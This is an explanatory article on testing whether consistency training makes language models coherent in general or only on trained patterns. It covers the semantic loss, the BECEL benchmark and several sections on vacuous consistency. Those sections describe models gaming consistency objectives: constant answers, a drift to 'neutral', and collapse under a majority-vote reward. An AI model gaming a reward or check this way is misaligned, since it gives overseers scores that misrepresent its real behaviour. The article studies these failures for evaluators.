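# How to test whether consistency training made a language model coherent in general or only on the patterns it was trained on

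## Consistency relations, consistency training and the two explanations of a better score

A large language model answers each question separately, and nothing in ordinary training makes its answers consistent with one another. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) asked Meta's LLaMa-2 70b whether an albatross is an organism and whether an albatross is not an organism. The model answered "true" to both.

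Self-consistency is the agreement of a model's answers with one another, and these two answers lack it. The property is separate from truth. A model that calls the albatross a fish and denies that it is a bird contradicts nothing and is wrong twice. (Researchers also use "self-consistency" for a method of sampling many answers to one question and taking a majority vote, which is a different matter.)

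Consistency training is further training (fine-tuning) that rewards a language model for giving compatible answers to related questions. The model's score on the relations it was trained on then tends to rise, but it is hard to tell whether the model has become more coherent in general or has only learned the particular patterns that earned the reward.

### The relation types

A relation type is a kind of logical link between answers. A constraint is one instance of a relation type, applied to particular questions, that rules out some combinations of answers. In the table, P(A) is the probability the model gives to statement A, with a plain yes counted as 1 and a plain no as 0.

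| Relation type | Formula | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Either the shop opens on Sundays or it does not. |
| Symmetry | R(x, y) = R(y, x) | If Ann is married to Ben, Ben is married to Ann. |
| Implication | A → B, so P(A) ≤ P(B) | If it is a sparrow, it is a bird. |
| Contraposition | not B → not A | If it is not a bird, it is not a sparrow. |
| Transitivity | R(x, y) and R(y, z) → R(x, z) | Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carl, so Ann is older than Carl. |
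| Additivity of probabilities | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if A and B exclude each other | A 30% chance that the parcel comes on Monday and a 20% chance that it comes on Tuesday make a 50% chance of one or the other. |
| Additivity of labels | f(x) = f(y) = c → f(x + y) = c | Two favourable reviews, pasted together, make a favourable text. |

Consistency relations take their form from logic, but whether one applies depends on the subject matter. A test item that assumes a relation where it doesn't hold will mark a correct model as inconsistent. Symmetry, for example, holds for "is married to" but not for "is the mother of". Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, a benchmark of 19 consistency tests, point out that negating a news sentence about a footballer's contract leaves it a sports story, so negation shouldn't be used to test consistency in topic classification. Researchers disagree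 on whether a model that labels two sentences neutral, meaning that neither supports nor contradicts the other, must keep that label when the sentences are swapped.

Contradiction is the standard example of a symmetric relation, since if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. Models sometimes violate even this symmetry. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports 49 asymmetric judgements among 495 pairs of mathematical sentences. BERT, an earlier language model, did far worse in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019). When it called a pair a contradiction, it had about a 60% chance of judging the swapped pair inconsistently.

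Contraposition needs its own score because a model works from the wording, and a contrapositive is worded differently from the implication it is logically equivalent to. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for seven configurations of recent models on 350 families of reworded questions. With extended reasoning off, GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right. It stayed consistent on every De Morgan rewrite (for example, turning "not both" into "at least one is not") but on only 72.4% of contrapositions. With reasoning set to high, it stayed consistent on 94.5% of contrapositions.

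Attributing a failure to the right relation also takes some care. Calanzone and colleagues present LLaMa-2 70b as violating contraposition because it rejected "an albatross is not a living thing" and accepted "an albatross is not an organism". Those answers satisfy "if not a living thing, then not an organism", because a conditional whose first part is false is true whatever the second part is. The failure is one of negation, because the model also answered that an albatross is an organism, which contradicts its answer that an albatross is not an organism.

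*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the question-answering model Macaw violating transitivity. Macaw answered yes when asked whether a magpie is a bird and whether a bird has wings, but no when asked whether a magpie has wings. Applying transitivity repeatedly forms a chain that links the first statement in a series to the last, and the number of steps is the chain length.

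The name "additivity" covers two largely unrelated requirements. In probability theory, it means that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events sum to the probability that one of them happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) also handles overlapping events by counting only the part of B outside A: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested the same idea on classification. One question asked for the probability of a broad category, such as questions about a location, and another for the probabilities of all the specific labels. The probabilities of the specific kinds of location should add up to that of the broad category. On a scale from 0 (exact agreement) to 1, the average gap ranged from 0.219 to 0.349 across three datasets for a commercial system called Jev, and from 0.424 to 0.689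 for Laya, a model with about 421 million parameters.

The other requirement is additive consistency in Jang and colleagues' benchmark. If a classifier gives two texts the same label, it should also give that label to the two texts joined together. This rule depends on what the labels mean and involves no probabilities, so a result for one kind of additivity is no evidence about the other. Anyone reading a table of scores should check which kind the scores measure.

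### Checks without an answer key

Most tests of a model need someone who knows the right answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a test for cases where nobody does, either because the model outperforms people or because the questions are about the future. The test checks whether the model's answers to a set of questions satisfy a known relation that must hold between the true answers. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

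They found such errors in systems that no human could grade move by move. Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, changed its estimate of the winning chances by up to 69% when the researchers rotated or mirrored a position in ways that don't affect the game. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to a suspect but not to the same suspect with a worse criminal record.

Violating one of these checks proves that the model made an error, but passing them all doesn't show that its answers are correct, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. If training against the checks removes contradictions from the relations that evaluators test without improving the model's judgement, the checks stop finding errors that are still there.

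### Training with the semantic loss

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. Calanzone and colleagues used the semantic loss, which earlier work on combining logic with neural networks had introduced:

loss = −ln P(the constraint holds)

For each constraint, the procedure runs the model on every question involved and records the probability of a "yes". It then lists all combinations of true and false answers and adds up the probabilities of those that satisfy the constraint. The probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities of its individual answers, which treats the answers as independent. Training then adjusts the model's weights to move the sum towards 1 and the loss towards 0.

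In one of their examples, f1 is "a daffodil is a flower", f2 is "a daffodil is mortal", and f1 implies f2. Suppose the model gives f1 a probability of 0.9 and f2 a probability of 0.6.

| f1 | f2 | Probability | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | holds |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | fails |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | holds |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | holds |

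The three rows that satisfy the constraint sum to 0.64, which is also 1 − 0.9 × 0.4. The loss is −ln 0.64, or 0.45.

A value of 0.64 is worse than chance. A model that gave 0.5 to both statements would satisfy the implication with probability 0.75, since three of the four rows of the truth table allow it. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) evaluate models with the same quantity in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, and compare it with chance for this reason.

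The loss can fall in more than one way. Raising the probability of f2 from 0.6 to 0.9 brings it down to 0.09. Lowering the probability of f1 from 0.9 to 0.25 brings it down to 0.11, but the model then gives a low probability to the true fact that a daffodil is a flower. Calanzone and colleagues deal with this by adding known facts to the constraint. Once the constraint also states that f1 is true, only the first row, where f1 and f2 are both true, satisfies it. With the original probabilities, the loss is then −ln 0.54, or 0.62, and the easiest way to reduce it is to raise the probability of f2.

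Because the semantic loss treats answers as independent, training on it favours firm answers as well as consistent ones. A forecaster that gives 0.5 to an uncertain event and 0.5 to its negation is perfectly coherent by the negation formula. But the semantic loss treats the two answers as separate coin tosses, so the chance that exactly one is true is only 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption can bias what a model learns. An evaluator who scores probabilities after such training should expect the negation formula and the semantic loss to disagree in places.

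Developers can also train for consistency with losses derived from logical rules. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, such losses removed nearly all the symmetry and transitivity violations they targeted. Developers can instead fine-tune a model on its own consistent outputs, or reward consistency in reinforcement learning. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes attempts at both, on models that judge whether a scenario breaks a set of rules. In preliminary experiments, fine-tuning on consistent reasoning took a lot of resources and the models tended to generalise poorly to scenarios outside the training set, so the paper uses a reward instead.

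### General disposition or patched pattern

Suppose a developer trains a model on negation, using statements about animals that all have the form "an X is a Y" or "an X is not a Y". The model's negation score rises from 50% to 95%.

The model may have acquired a general coherence disposition, a tendency to keep its answers consistent even on relations, subjects and wordings absent from training. Or it may have acquired a patched pattern, consistent behaviour limited to the relations, subjects or wordings in the training set. For instance, it might have learned to reverse its answer whenever "not" follows "is" in a sentence about an animal. The semantic loss doesn't favour either explanation, because both lower it. Both also predict a score of 95% on further questions of the same kind. Their predictions differ only when the test includes relations, subjects or wordings that were absent from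 training.

| New in the test | Prediction of a general disposition | Prediction of a patched pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Relation type: implication, after training on negation | Consistency on implication improves too | No improvement, or a decline |
| Entities: animals absent from training | The gain is about as large as for the trained animals | The gain shrinks or vanishes |
| Domain: statements about law or medicine | Most of the gain remains | The gain stays with animals |
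| Chain length: four steps, after training on one or two | Consistency improves on long chains too, with some loss as errors add up | The gain ends at the trained lengths |
| Wording: "it is false that an X is a Y" | The gain remains | The gain disappears with the familiar sentence form |

These predictions concern a model's gain over its own score before consistency training, because raw scores can mislead in both directions. A coherent model may fail on long chains because it lacks the facts, and another may already have handled implication well without consistency training.

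The two explanations are the ends of a scale, and most trained models will probably fall between them. A model could become more consistent about every animal it knows, and across most wordings, and still show no gain on implication. Calanzone and colleagues found that training on one relation helped several others and harmed some. The rows of the table are largely independent, so success with unseen animals is little evidence of success with unseen relations. An evaluator learns more by measuring how far the gain extends in each row than by asking which explanation is true.

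Published expectations differ on whether consistency training will generalize. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, are hopeful. They define self-consistency very broadly, as the requirement that whenever a set of inputs stands in some relation, the outputs stand in a matching one. A consistency function scores 0 if they do and −1 if they do not. This definition covers logical relations as well as giving the same factual answer to users with different opinions. Since a single function can cover all of these cases, Pres and colleagues argue for training consistency at a general level instead of repairing failures one at a time. They suggest that this training may carry over to relations outside the training set, just as instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to follow requests, carries over to kinds of request that it never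 included.

This is a conjecture in a position paper, supported by an analogy with instruction tuning. The analogy is imperfect because instruction tuning draws on a wide range of tasks, while the consistency training described above used a handful of relation types. Pres and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to avoid contradiction trivially, by becoming too cautious to commit to an answer (a form of vacuous consistency), and they recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness.

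Calanzone and colleagues are more guarded, advising practitioners to fine-tune on the constraints their application will need and, when in doubt, on all the available constraints together. This is sensible if gains stay close to what the training covered, and it does little harm if they extend further.

Fluri and colleagues raised the question of transfer in 2023, using prompts as a simple substitute for training. A prompt that made GPT-4 work out the opposite question before answering cut its strong violations of negation from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%, but its strong violations under paraphrase rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. They called this a small bit of evidence, which is fair, since a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Paleka and colleagues later adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy chosen checks, and they also saw no reliable transfer to other checks. They still expect that it would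 be difficult for a forecaster to pass many different checks at once without a consistent picture of the world. Developers can only train and test on a finite list of relations, so any consistency beyond that list has to come from transfer.

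## Why a gain on the training distribution overstates what transfers

Developers usually test consistency training first on in-distribution questions, meaning new constraints with the same relations, subjects and wordings as the training data. Scores on these questions can rise for five reasons other than improved general coherence. The test and training sets may share relation types, entities and closely linked facts, or sentence frames. The model may have learned to satisfy constraints vacuously, for example by giving every question the same answer. The developer may also have picked the model because it did well on the same checks that appear in the published results. A single in-distribution score can't separate these effects from any general improvement.

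### Overlap between training and test questions

Testing a model only on the type of relation it was trained on doesn't show whether it is consistent on other types, even if its score is almost perfect. When Calanzone and colleagues trained LLaMa-2 7b on implication, its self-consistency on new implications rose from 0.45 to 0.99. But its self-consistency on negation fell from 0.34 to 0.01, which means it gave a statement and its negation the same answer almost every time.

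Overlap in facts is harder to spot. A constraint links several facts, and a model that has learned those facts will satisfy it without using the link. Calanzone and colleagues saw this with BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and implications, mostly about animals and plants. They fine-tuned Macaw without constraints, using cross-entropy, the ordinary method of training on questions and their correct answers. After training on 75% of the facts about seven entities, Macaw scored 0.98 on implications about 85 test entities, the same as a version trained with the semantic loss on the same share of facts. The researchers describe the ordinary model as cheating because it had learned the conclusions directly. Animals share many properties, so facts about an albatross help with questions about a sparrow.

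Familiarity with the entities doesn't explain every good score. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 open models with prompts that stated two relationships among three entities and asked about another relationship that followed from them. In most settings the larger models answered reliably, even when the names were new to them and memorised facts could not have helped. But the prompt supplied the facts, and a model may combine facts in a prompt well while its stored beliefs still conflict.

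A third shortcut is possible when software generates thousands of statements and negations from a few shared templates, because a model can then succeed with a rule about word positions. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a stricter design for logical formulas, leaving exactly one pattern out of the training data, such as an "and" sign directly followed by a "not" sign, and then testing the network on formulas that contain it.

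Even the choice of answer words affects the score. The LLaMa-2 7b model trained on implication scored 0.07 on reverse implication (contraposition) when it had to answer "true" or "false", and 0.96 when it had to answer "right" or "wrong". Its average over four pairs of answer words was 0.52, which doesn't describe how it behaved with any of them.

### Vacuous consistency

Most constraints rule out only some combinations of answers, and a model can often settle on an allowed combination without using the relation. The earlier example used the implication "if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal". The model gave a probability of p1 = 0.9 that a daffodil is a flower and p2 = 0.6 that it is mortal, so the implication held with a probability of 1 − p1 × (1 − p2) = 0.64. If training lowers p1 to 0.1 and leaves p2 at 0.6, this probability rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96 and the semantic loss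 falls from 0.45 to 0.04, although the model has learned nothing about whether daffodils are mortal.

The starting point determines which change pays off faster. A small increase in p2 raises the probability of satisfaction by p1 times that amount. An equally small decrease in p1 raises it by (1 − p2) times that amount. Giving up the antecedent is therefore the faster route whenever p1 + p2 is less than 1. In the daffodil example the sum is 1.5, so the loss pulls harder on the consequent. With p1 = 0.5 and p2 = 0.2, it pulls harder on the antecedent. The vacuous solution is thus most attractive when the model doubts the consequent, which is also when the constraint could have taught it the most. (This treats the two answers as free to move separately, while in a real network they share weights.)

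*Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this problem in classifiers of handwritten digits. The researchers removed the labels from all images of the digit 6 and replaced them with the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A classifier trained with the semantic loss satisfied the rule on 97.0% of the sixes in the test but recognised none of them, because it had learned not to classify the rotated images as 9s. A classifier trained with the researchers' own method satisfied the rule on 98.9% of the sixes and recognised 97.7% of them. The two satisfaction rates differ by less than two percentage points, although only the second classifier had learned to recognise the digit.

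Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, ran a similar experiment and got the same result for the semantic loss. The classifier avoided the 9 every time and never recognised a 6. In this experiment, the classifier trained with Li and colleagues' method recognised no sixes either, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a training method designed to prevent shortcuts has worked. Both papers report separately how often the model rejects the antecedent and how often it accepts the consequent, which exposes the failure.

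These were small image classifiers, but language models can collapse in a similar way. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers. When the model trained on about 17,000 competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests rose for 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to give the same final answer almost regardless of the question. As the researchers point out, giving every prompt the same response earns the maximum reward. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that a fixed bonus for rare answers can prevent the collapse if the developer adds it before the training algorithm rescales the rewards, but not after. Collapse can therefore depend on training details that an outside evaluator may never see.

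### What constant answers score

The simplest vacuous strategy is to ignore the question. The table shows how three such strategies score on the relation types defined earlier.

| Relation type | Always "yes" | Always "no" | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Symmetry | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Implication | 100% | 100% or undefined | 100% |
| Contraposition | 100% | 100% or undefined | 100% |
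| Transitivity | 100% | 100% or undefined | 100% |
| Additivity of probabilities | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Additivity of labels | 100% | 100% | No label to score |

If the evaluator counts only constraints whose antecedent the model accepts, a model that always says "no" has an undefined score. It accepts no antecedents, so its score is zero divided by zero.

Of the relations in the table, only negation detects both a model that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no", and only additivity of probabilities detects one that always answers 50%. No constant answer satisfies both relations, because negation requires the constant to be 0.5 and additivity requires it to equal twice itself, which only 0 does.

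A long list of checks doesn't solve the problem by itself. Paleka and colleagues use ten checks for forecasters. By their formulas, a forecaster that gives every event a probability of 0% satisfies nine of the ten and fails only negation. One that always gives 100% satisfies eight, and one that always gives 50% satisfies seven. An evaluator who reported the share of checks passed would give the first forecaster 90%.

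A test set can also favour a model that always gives the same answer. Calanzone and colleagues tested their models on EntailmentBank, a collection of science statements linked by implications, and treated every statement as true. Their negation-trained model scored 0.99 without ever saying "no". It answered "yes" to 2,538 of the 2,635 statements and gave invalid answers to the rest. When the answer words were "true" and "false", the same model never said "false", but it gave 1,695 invalid answers and scored 0.05 or lower.

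### A shift towards "neutral"

*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) gives unusually detailed counts, which show how much of a gain can come from a change in the answers a model prefers. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The researchers trained BERT on two labelled collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, and then trained it again with extra losses for symmetry and transitivity. These losses used copies of the labelled pairs with the sentences swapped, 100,000 unlabelled pairs and 100,000 unlabelled triples of sentences. The unlabelled sentences were image captions, sampled at random from the same topic. The consistency test used another 100,000 triples sampled in the same way, so it was in-distribution.

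The study measured a global and a conditional violation rate. The global rate is the share of all test items that break a constraint. The conditional rate is the share among only those items where the model's answers make the constraint's antecedent true.

| Measure | Without consistency losses | With consistency losses |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry violations, global | 19.3% | 1.1% |
| Symmetry violations, conditional | 59.7% | 25.5% |
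| Transitivity violations, global | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Transitivity violations, conditional | 15.2% | 4.2% |
| Accuracy on SNLI | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on MultiNLI | 84.0% | 84.2% |

Violations almost disappeared when measured by the global rate. But in the run for which the paper gives full counts, BERT called 73,425 of 100,000 caption pairs neutral in both orders, up from 39,231. A model that always answered "neutral" would have no violations, because the symmetry constraint concerns only contradictions and every transitivity rule needs at least one entailment or contradiction in its antecedent.

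The drop in predicted contradictions would by itself have removed most of the symmetry violations. Before the extra training, BERT labeled 26,803 pairs a contradiction in at least one order, and 60% of them (16,091) violated symmetry. Afterward, it labeled only 5,327 pairs this way. At the same 60% rate, those pairs would have produced about 3,200 violations. The actual number was 1,302, so the model also became more consistent on the contradictions it still predicted.

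The conditional violation rates show that the gains on transitivity were limited. Under one rule, if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. The global violation rate for this rule fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, but the conditional rate fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%. For chains of two entailments, the conditional rate fell from 16.0% to 15.1%. It fell by a larger proportion only on the two rules whose conclusion is "not a contradiction" or "not an entailment", and "neutral" satisfies both.

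The researchers respond to this worry by saying that they had expected more neutral answers, because two random captions on the same topic are usually unrelated, and that accuracy on the labelled tests had not fallen. Both points are fair, but the researchers also note that the labelled tests contain only about 7,000 neutral examples, and they doubt that these can represent the practically endless supply of unrelated sentences. Stable accuracy on SNLI therefore doesn't show whether the new neutral answers on the captions were right. Labels for a few hundred of the caption pairs would have helped to answer that. They also warn that with no labelled data, the two losses can push every prediction to "neutral".

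A shift toward neutral answers can also look like transfer between relation types. The conditional transitivity rate fell from 15.2% to 6.3% in a version of the model trained only on symmetry. That drop may be genuine transfer, but more neutral answers could produce part of it.

### The denominator of an implication score

Calanzone and colleagues compute implication self-consistency as

1 − (constraints with an accepted antecedent and a rejected consequent) / (constraints with an accepted antecedent)

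One row of their results shows that a model can keep most of its consistency score while rejecting almost all true facts. They fine-tuned Macaw by cross-entropy on a subset of BeliefBank that left out the facts appearing only as consequents. About 90% of the facts in the data are false, and the model came to label almost everything false. Its F1 score on facts, which combines the share of its "true" answers that are correct with the share of true facts it accepts and runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Its implication consistency fell only from 0.83 to 0.72.

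When a model rejects almost every statement, most constraints drop out of the denominator. The 0.72 covers only constraints whose antecedents Macaw still accepted. To illustrate with invented counts, suppose there are 1,000 constraints. The original model accepts 500 antecedents and breaks 85 of those constraints, for a score of 0.83. The fine-tuned model accepts 25 and breaks 7, for a score of 0.72. Dividing by all 1,000 constraints would be worse, because the original model would score 0.915 and the nearly useless fine-tuned model 0.993. But readers also need to know that the restricted denominator shrank from 500 to 25.

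The same problem affects an apparent case of transfer in this paper. Training LLaMa-2 7b on negation seemed to raise its consistency on reverse implication from 0.47 to 0.72, averaged over four pairs of answer words. With two of those pairs, "correct/incorrect" and "right/wrong", the trained model scored 1.00 on reverse implication, but its F1 on facts was 0.00 and its negation score was 0.01 or lower. A model that rejects every statement would get the same scores. Reverse implication rose from 0.22 to 0.86 with one of the other two pairs and fell from 0.04 to 0.00 with the other.

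### Selecting a model on the reported checks

Developers save many versions of a model during training and keep the best one. If they choose it using the same checks they later report, the reported score will be too high. Suppose 20 versions are all 80% consistent, and the developers score each on 200 constraints. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. Versions from a single training run make many of the same mistakes, so the effect will usually be smaller.

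Choosing models by consistency also favours vacuous solutions. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, larger weights on the consistency losses significantly reduced accuracy on development data, and the researchers suspect this happened because the losses pushed the models towards "neutral". They discarded those models because they chose their settings by accuracy alone, but a developer choosing by consistency might have kept them. It is safest to train on one set of constraints, choose the model using another, and report the score on a third that nobody consults until the end.

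### What to report beside the consistency score

Evaluators should score the constant answers with their own code and test set. This shows how the code handles a zero denominator and whether the facts in the test favour one answer. If a trained model does no better than the best constant answer on a relation, its score on that relation is no evidence of coherence.

Evaluators should also report how many constraints have an antecedent the model accepts, before and after training. If this number falls sharply, the scores before and after training describe different sets of constraints. It then helps to compare the two versions of the model on the constraints whose antecedent both accept, and to report separately how often each version accepts the consequent.

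Evaluators should report accuracy alongside consistency, and should break it down by true and false statements, or by label, because overall accuracy can hide a model's failure on an entire class. On data like BeliefBank, a model that always says "no" is about 90% accurate but has an F1 of 0. The digit classifier that recognised no sixes was still 85.5% accurate overall.

The labelled questions should also come from the same source as the constraints, because a general benchmark may miss the damage. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that collapsed during majority-vote training on mathematics and began putting the same wrong answer in the box used for grading. Its scores on coding and multi-subject tests, which don't use the box, stayed about the same.

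Paleka and colleagues warn more broadly that a model can learn to game consistency once it becomes a training target. Among the forecasters they tested, the overall correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the dataset and the measure. But the adjusted forecasts described earlier were not reliably more accurate. A correlation found among models that weren't optimised for consistency may not hold once a model is optimised for it.

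They suggest that future work either draw a random selection of checks for each question or have an adversarial agent write checks that it expects the model to fail. Random selection makes it harder to tune a model to one check, but it often misses a model that gives constant answers. If a developer draws five of the ten checks at random, the negation check is left out half the time, and the forecaster that always answers 0 then passes every check. A competent adversary would ask about a negation immediately. In an evaluation, the adversary's checks must also stay out of the training data, or they become one more pattern for the model to learn.

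## Scoring negation, symmetry, transitivity and additivity together

No single relation type exposes every shortcut, so an evaluation has to score several. The evaluator must decide which relations apply to which tasks and how to combine scores that measure different things. BECEL, a 2022 benchmark, covers five relation types. Its first results, though from models that are now old, still show how a score from one relation or one task can mislead.

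### How BECEL builds its test sets

Jang and colleagues started from seven existing datasets. SNLI and RTE test natural language inference. In MRPC, the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in WiC, whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about passages, SST-2 contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and AG-News contains news articles to sort into four topics.

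BECEL's 19 test sets apply five relations to these datasets: negation, symmetry, transitivity, additivity of labels, and paraphrase. Paraphrase requires the same answer to a reworded question.

| Relation | Datasets and number of items | How the researchers made the items |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | All seven, from 140 (WiC) to 4,406 (SNLI) | Reworded one input with a paraphrasing tool, and kept it if annotators rated the similarity at 4 or more out of 5 |
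| Negation | BoolQ 401, SNLI 2,204, RTE 153, MRPC 290 | Inserted "not" or swapped one word for its antonym, and kept the result if the similarity rating was 2 or less |
| Symmetry | SNLI 3,237, RTE 1,241, MRPC 3,668, WiC 5,428 | Swapped the two sentences |
| Transitivity | SNLI 2,375, WiC 3,162 | Combined two items that share a sentence into a third |
| Additivity of labels | SST-2 and AG-News, about 53,000 each | Joined two texts that have the same label |

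Items like these are easy to generate, but the relation has to hold for each one. AG-News has no negation test because a negated sports story is still a sports story, and WiC has none because negating a sentence doesn't change the sense of the target word. Symmetry doesn't apply to BoolQ because a question and a passage can't be swapped. A relation may also apply to only some of a task's labels. If a sentence entails a hypothesis, it contradicts the opposite hypothesis, but nothing similar follows when the label is "neutral". BECEL therefore builds its SNLI negation items only from pairs labeled "entailment".

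Transitivity was harder to test on SNLI because its items share their first sentence, not their second, so the researchers had to rearrange the usual rules. Under one new rule, if P entails H and P contradicts Z, then H contradicts Z. This isn't valid in general. "A man is asleep" entails "there is a man" and contradicts "the man is running", but "there is a man" doesn't contradict "the man is running". The researchers noticed the rules failed on some items, so they had three annotators check each item and kept it only if at least two approved. Without that check, the test would have marked correct models as inconsistent.

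### The inconsistency formulas

BECEL measures inconsistency, so lower scores are better. For paraphrase and symmetry, the two answers should match:

inconsistency = 1 − (pairs with the same answer) / (all pairs)

For negation they should differ:

inconsistency = 1 − (pairs with different answers) / (all pairs)

When there are three possible labels, the negation formula counts some wrong answers as consistent. For example, a model that changes its answer from "entailment" to "neutral" after a negation counts as consistent, although the right answer is "contradiction".

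Transitivity and additivity use a conditional version, because each new item depends on two source items. If the model gets a source item wrong, the rule may no longer say anything about the third answer. The formula therefore uses only the set C of new items for which the model answered both source items correctly:

conditional inconsistency = 1 − (items in C that the model answers correctly) / (items in C)

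Suppose there are 1,000 new items and the model answers both source items correctly for 600 of them. Only those 600 count, so if the model gets 540 of them right, its conditional inconsistency is 10%.

Jang and colleagues use a ten-item example to show why accuracy can't replace these scores. The correct answer is "true" for every item. In the original sentence order, the model gets the last two items wrong, and in the swapped order it gets the first two wrong. Its accuracy is 80% in both orders, but its answers differ on four items, so its inconsistency is 40%. If it had made the same two mistakes in both orders, its accuracy would still have been 80%, but its inconsistency would have been 0%. With two possible answers, 80% accuracy in both orders allows any inconsistency from 0% to 40%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

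### Why one relation or one task misleads

The researchers fine-tuned 14 models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5, on each task. The table gives the lowest and highest inconsistency among the 14 for some of the test sets.

| Relation | Dataset | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | SNLI | 5.4% | 30.0% |
| Negation | MRPC | 25.2% | 90.8% |
| Symmetry | MRPC | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Symmetry | RTE | 6.7% | 33.3% |
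| Transitivity | SNLI | 2.5% | 10.4% |
| Transitivity | WiC | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| Additivity of labels | SST-2 | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Additivity of labels | AG-News | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Testing only on SNLI would have suggested that most of these models handled logical relations fairly well. For example, the larger version of Electra had a negation inconsistency of 5.4% on SNLI but 77.0% on MRPC, and a transitivity inconsistency of 2.5% on SNLI but 46.5% on WiC. Part of the gap on negation comes from a word cue in SNLI's training data.

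The transitivity scores on WiC are about what guessing would produce, even though the new items came from the models' training data. WiC has only two answers, so a model that guessed would get half of the items wrong. Jang and colleagues considered whether training set size explained the gap between SNLI and WiC, since SNLI has about 500,000 training examples and WiC about 6,000. When they cut SNLI to 6,000 examples, the smaller Electra's inconsistency rose from 3.3% to 10.0%, still far below its 48.0% on WiC. They concluded that the nature of the task mattered more.

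Additivity had the opposite problem. Nearly every model was close to perfect on SST-2, so the test couldn't separate good models from mediocre ones. The test was easy because joining two favourable reviews gives a model more evidence for the same answer. If scores on a relation are already near the maximum before consistency training, an evaluator can't use it to detect improvement but can still check whether training made the model worse. A few hundred items are enough for that check, and the remaining items can test relations on which the model could still improve.

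Human results also indicate what score is attainable. When five people each answered 30 symmetry questions from MRPC, their inconsistency was 0.7%, compared with 3.7% for the best model.

### Later results for instruction-tuned models

Newer models improved unevenly. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, ran much of BECEL on ChatGPT and GPT-4 without fine-tuning them for the tasks. They left out additivity because earlier models had done well on it. On WiC transitivity, inconsistency was 12.3% for ChatGPT and 3.6% for GPT-4, far lower than for the older models. But on RTE symmetry, inconsistency was 45.0% for ChatGPT and 54.5% for GPT-4, higher than for any of the older models. A different prompt reduced GPT-4's figure to 17.0%, so prompt wording can matter as much as the choice of model.

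Jang and Lukasiewicz also found that negation and symmetry need a conditional score. Suppose two sentences mean the same thing, but the model wrongly says they don't. The second sentence is then negated, and the model again says that the meanings differ, which is now correct. The original formula counts the matching answers as a violation, although the model's only mistake was its first answer. When they counted only the pairs that the model had initially judged correctly, ChatGPT's negation inconsistency on MRPC fell from 26.0% to 7.0%, while its symmetry inconsistency on WiC rose from 20.0% to 25.8%. An evaluator should report both versions of the score.

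Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, compared the original LLaMA-7B with ten versions instruction-tuned on different datasets. They fine-tuned each model on four of BECEL's tasks and reported consistency, so here higher is better. Average consistency under paraphrase was 84.7% for the original and 84.8% to 89.4% for the instruction-tuned versions. Under negation, it was 42.3% for the original and 42.8% to 51.9% for the instruction-tuned versions. They concluded that instruction tuning makes models more consistent in almost all cases.

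Symmetry doesn't fit that conclusion. The main results leave it out, but the appendix lists it for each task. Averaged over the four tasks, the symmetry score is 80.7% for the original model and lower for seven of the ten tuned models. Several of the drops are tiny, and the largest is to about 77%.

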